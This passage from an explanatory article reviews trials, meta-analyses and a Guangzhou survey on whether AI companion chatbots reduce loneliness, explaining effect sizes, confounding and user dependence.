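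The comparison wasn't quite even, because the human pairs had met briefly in the laboratory before they started texting. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) adds that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. If it didn't, the trial was a poor test of companionship. Most students also weren't very lonely at the start, which left less room for improvement, but the human group did improve, so some improvement was possible.

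The trial by Li, Dunn and colleagues and the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues conflict less than they appear to. De Freitas and colleagues asked about loneliness minutes after a conversation, while Li, Dunn and colleagues asked at the end of two weeks. A companion could make an evening less lonely, as a good film can, without changing how lonely a person generally feels. That relief might still be worth having for someone like a widow who dreads Sunday evenings.

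De Freitas and colleagues also found that 15 minutes with a chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as 15 minutes with a human stranger. The stranger was another online worker whom the participant would probably never meet again, so the conversation offered little of what may have helped the students.

Dunn cautions that students have many opportunities to meet people, and that a companion chatbot might do more for isolated older adults. It might also do less, since a chatbot may be a poorer substitute for a husband who has died than for the friends a student lacks for a term. Results from students can't show whether older adults would benefit more or less.

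### Trials with older adults

In *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults*, Gou, Lefebvre and colleagues (2026) pooled eight randomised trials with 611 participants. They reported effect sizes as Hedges' g, the gap between group averages relative to the typical spread, with a small correction for sample size. Negative values mean the treated group was less lonely or depressed. They rated the certainty of the evidence with GRADE, a system medical reviewers use to state how far they trust a result.

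| Outcome | Trials | People | Hedges' g (95% interval) | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 3 | 190 | −0.67 (−2.57 to 1.23) | Low |
| Depression | 7 | 533 | −0.25 (−0.48 to −0.02) | Moderate |

Gou and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on loneliness, which doesn't show that companions don't work. Their estimate of −0.67 would be a fairly large effect, but the interval runs from a very large benefit to serious harm. The estimate rests on only three trials, and their results differ so much that they can hardly show anything either way.

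The interval is so wide partly because the method is cautious. With three trials, the interval extends 4.3 standard errors either side of the average, rather than the 1.96 researchers use when they have plenty of data. The standard error is therefore about 1.90 / 4.3 = 0.44. Using 1.96 would have given an interval from about −1.54 to 0.20, which still includes zero.

The three loneliness trials also tested very different interventions. One used a conversational voice assistant, and one used a talking robot in care homes. The largest, with 118 participants, gave people with mild dementia weekly group sessions with PARO, a robot seal that doesn't converse. The pooled figure is therefore weak evidence about whether companion chatbots reduce loneliness.

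The depression result is firmer but provides little evidence that companions help. Programs for cognitive training reduced depression (−0.40), while those mainly intended for companionship had no clear effect (−0.07, interval −0.47 to 0.33).

A second meta-analysis seems more encouraging. In *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety*, Satake, Costello and colleagues (2026) found that loneliness improved by 0.35 standard deviations (interval 0.18 to 0.52) across ten studies of older people without cognitive impairment. However, this figure compares people's scores before and after they used the technology, without subtracting any change in a control group.

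The week-long experiment by De Freitas and colleagues shows why that matters. Its control group's loneliness fell by about 8.5 points between the first day and the seventh. The published comparisons imply a standard deviation of about 30 points, so the fall was roughly 0.28 standard deviations, not far below 0.35. The participants were younger and answered the same questions every day, so older people who answer twice, months apart, may not show the same fall. But they may improve for other reasons, since people often join a loneliness study when they feel particularly bad, and many would feel somewhat better later anyway.

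Satake and colleagues acknowledge these weaknesses and rated only one of their 17 studies as high quality. In all 17, the people assessing the outcome knew who had used the technology. Only one study used a large language model, and they left it out of the pooled figure because it didn't report the necessary averages. Neither meta-analysis can therefore show how current companions affect older people's loneliness.

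### Less lonely users in Guangzhou

Surveys can at least cover current chatbots. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* (Chen, Yang and Chang, 2026) surveyed 427 people aged 60 to 89 in Guangzhou, China, between March and May 2026. Of these, 168 had used AI in the previous three months for company or reassurance, or to share their feelings. Most used Doubao, a general-purpose Chinese chatbot.

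Among people with an average number of human contacts, companionship users scored about 1.2 points lower on a loneliness scale from 3 to 9 than others in similar circumstances. The gap was 1.6 points among people with relatively few family members and friends to turn to, and 0.7 among those with many. People with many friends were less lonely to begin with, so there was less room for a gap. Chatbots may also help most when people have little human company.

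The survey can't show that the chatbots caused any of this, because Chen and colleagues measured chatbot use and loneliness at the same time and people chose whether to use AI. To see how such a comparison can mislead, imagine two towns, each with 100 people who would score 4 for loneliness without a chatbot and 100 who would score 7. In the first town, the chatbot has no effect, but less lonely people are more likely to use it, so users score lower on average than non-users. In the second, the chatbot lowers every user's loneliness by one point, but lonelier people are more likely to use it, so users can still score higher on average than non-users.

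| | No effect | Lowers loneliness by 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Users among the 100 less lonely people | 60 | 20 |
| Users among the 100 lonelier people | 20 | 60 |
| Average loneliness of users | 4.75 | 5.25 |
| Average loneliness of non-users | 6.00 | 5.00 |

The useless chatbot appears to reduce loneliness by 1.25 points, about the same as the gap in Guangzhou, while the helpful one appears to increase it by 0.25 points. Anyone surveying either town would get the direction of the effect wrong.

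Chen and colleagues adjusted for age, education, health, recent bereavement and confidence with smartphone apps, among other things. This helps, because users were better educated and more confident with apps. But the survey didn't cover how lonely people had been before they tried AI, why they tried it or how good their relationships were. The researchers also recruited through community health centres and the surrounding neighbourhoods, so they probably missed some of the most isolated people.

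Researchers could follow people from before they first use a companion to see whether loneliness or use came first. Randomly offering the companion to only some people would better separate its effects from differences in who chooses to use one.

### Enjoyment, repair or dependence

Among the 168 companionship users in Guangzhou, those who depended more on AI were lonelier. Chen and colleagues measured dependence with four statements, such as finding it hard to stop a conversation or feeling unsettled when the app was unavailable. Each extra point of dependence, on a scale from 1 to 5, was associated with about 0.75 points more loneliness. By rough calculation, a user would be as lonely as a similar non-user at a dependence score of about 4.25, compared with an average of 2.7.

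The direction of causation is again unclear. Dependence may deepen loneliness if the chatbot takes the place of other people, or lonely people may depend on a chatbot because they have nobody else. The scale is also new, and the researchers have not yet validated it.

How often people used AI had no clear relationship with loneliness once the analysis accounted for dependence. In *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship*, Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025) surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and also found that use didn't directly predict loneliness. People with similar habits differed greatly in how they were doing. Some felt more confident socially, while others seemed at risk of withdrawing further.

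De Freitas and colleagues found that loneliness fell slightly more among people who sent more messages, by 0.08 points per message. But every session lasted 15 minutes, so those people had livelier conversations rather than longer ones.

Suppose three people each talk to a companion for an hour a day. One enjoys telling it about her garden. Another spends half the hour correcting it because it keeps confusing his two sons. The third can't sleep until it has reassured her. Judged by usage alone, the three cases are equally successful. A developer who trains a companion to lengthen conversations could be encouraging any of these habits.

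The transcript would show the man's trouble, since he repeats himself and corrects the chatbot. The two women may be much harder to tell apart, because both have long, warm conversations and might give the companion full marks for empathy. A researcher would have to ask them what happens when the companion isn't available, and the gardener might say she would ring her sister instead.
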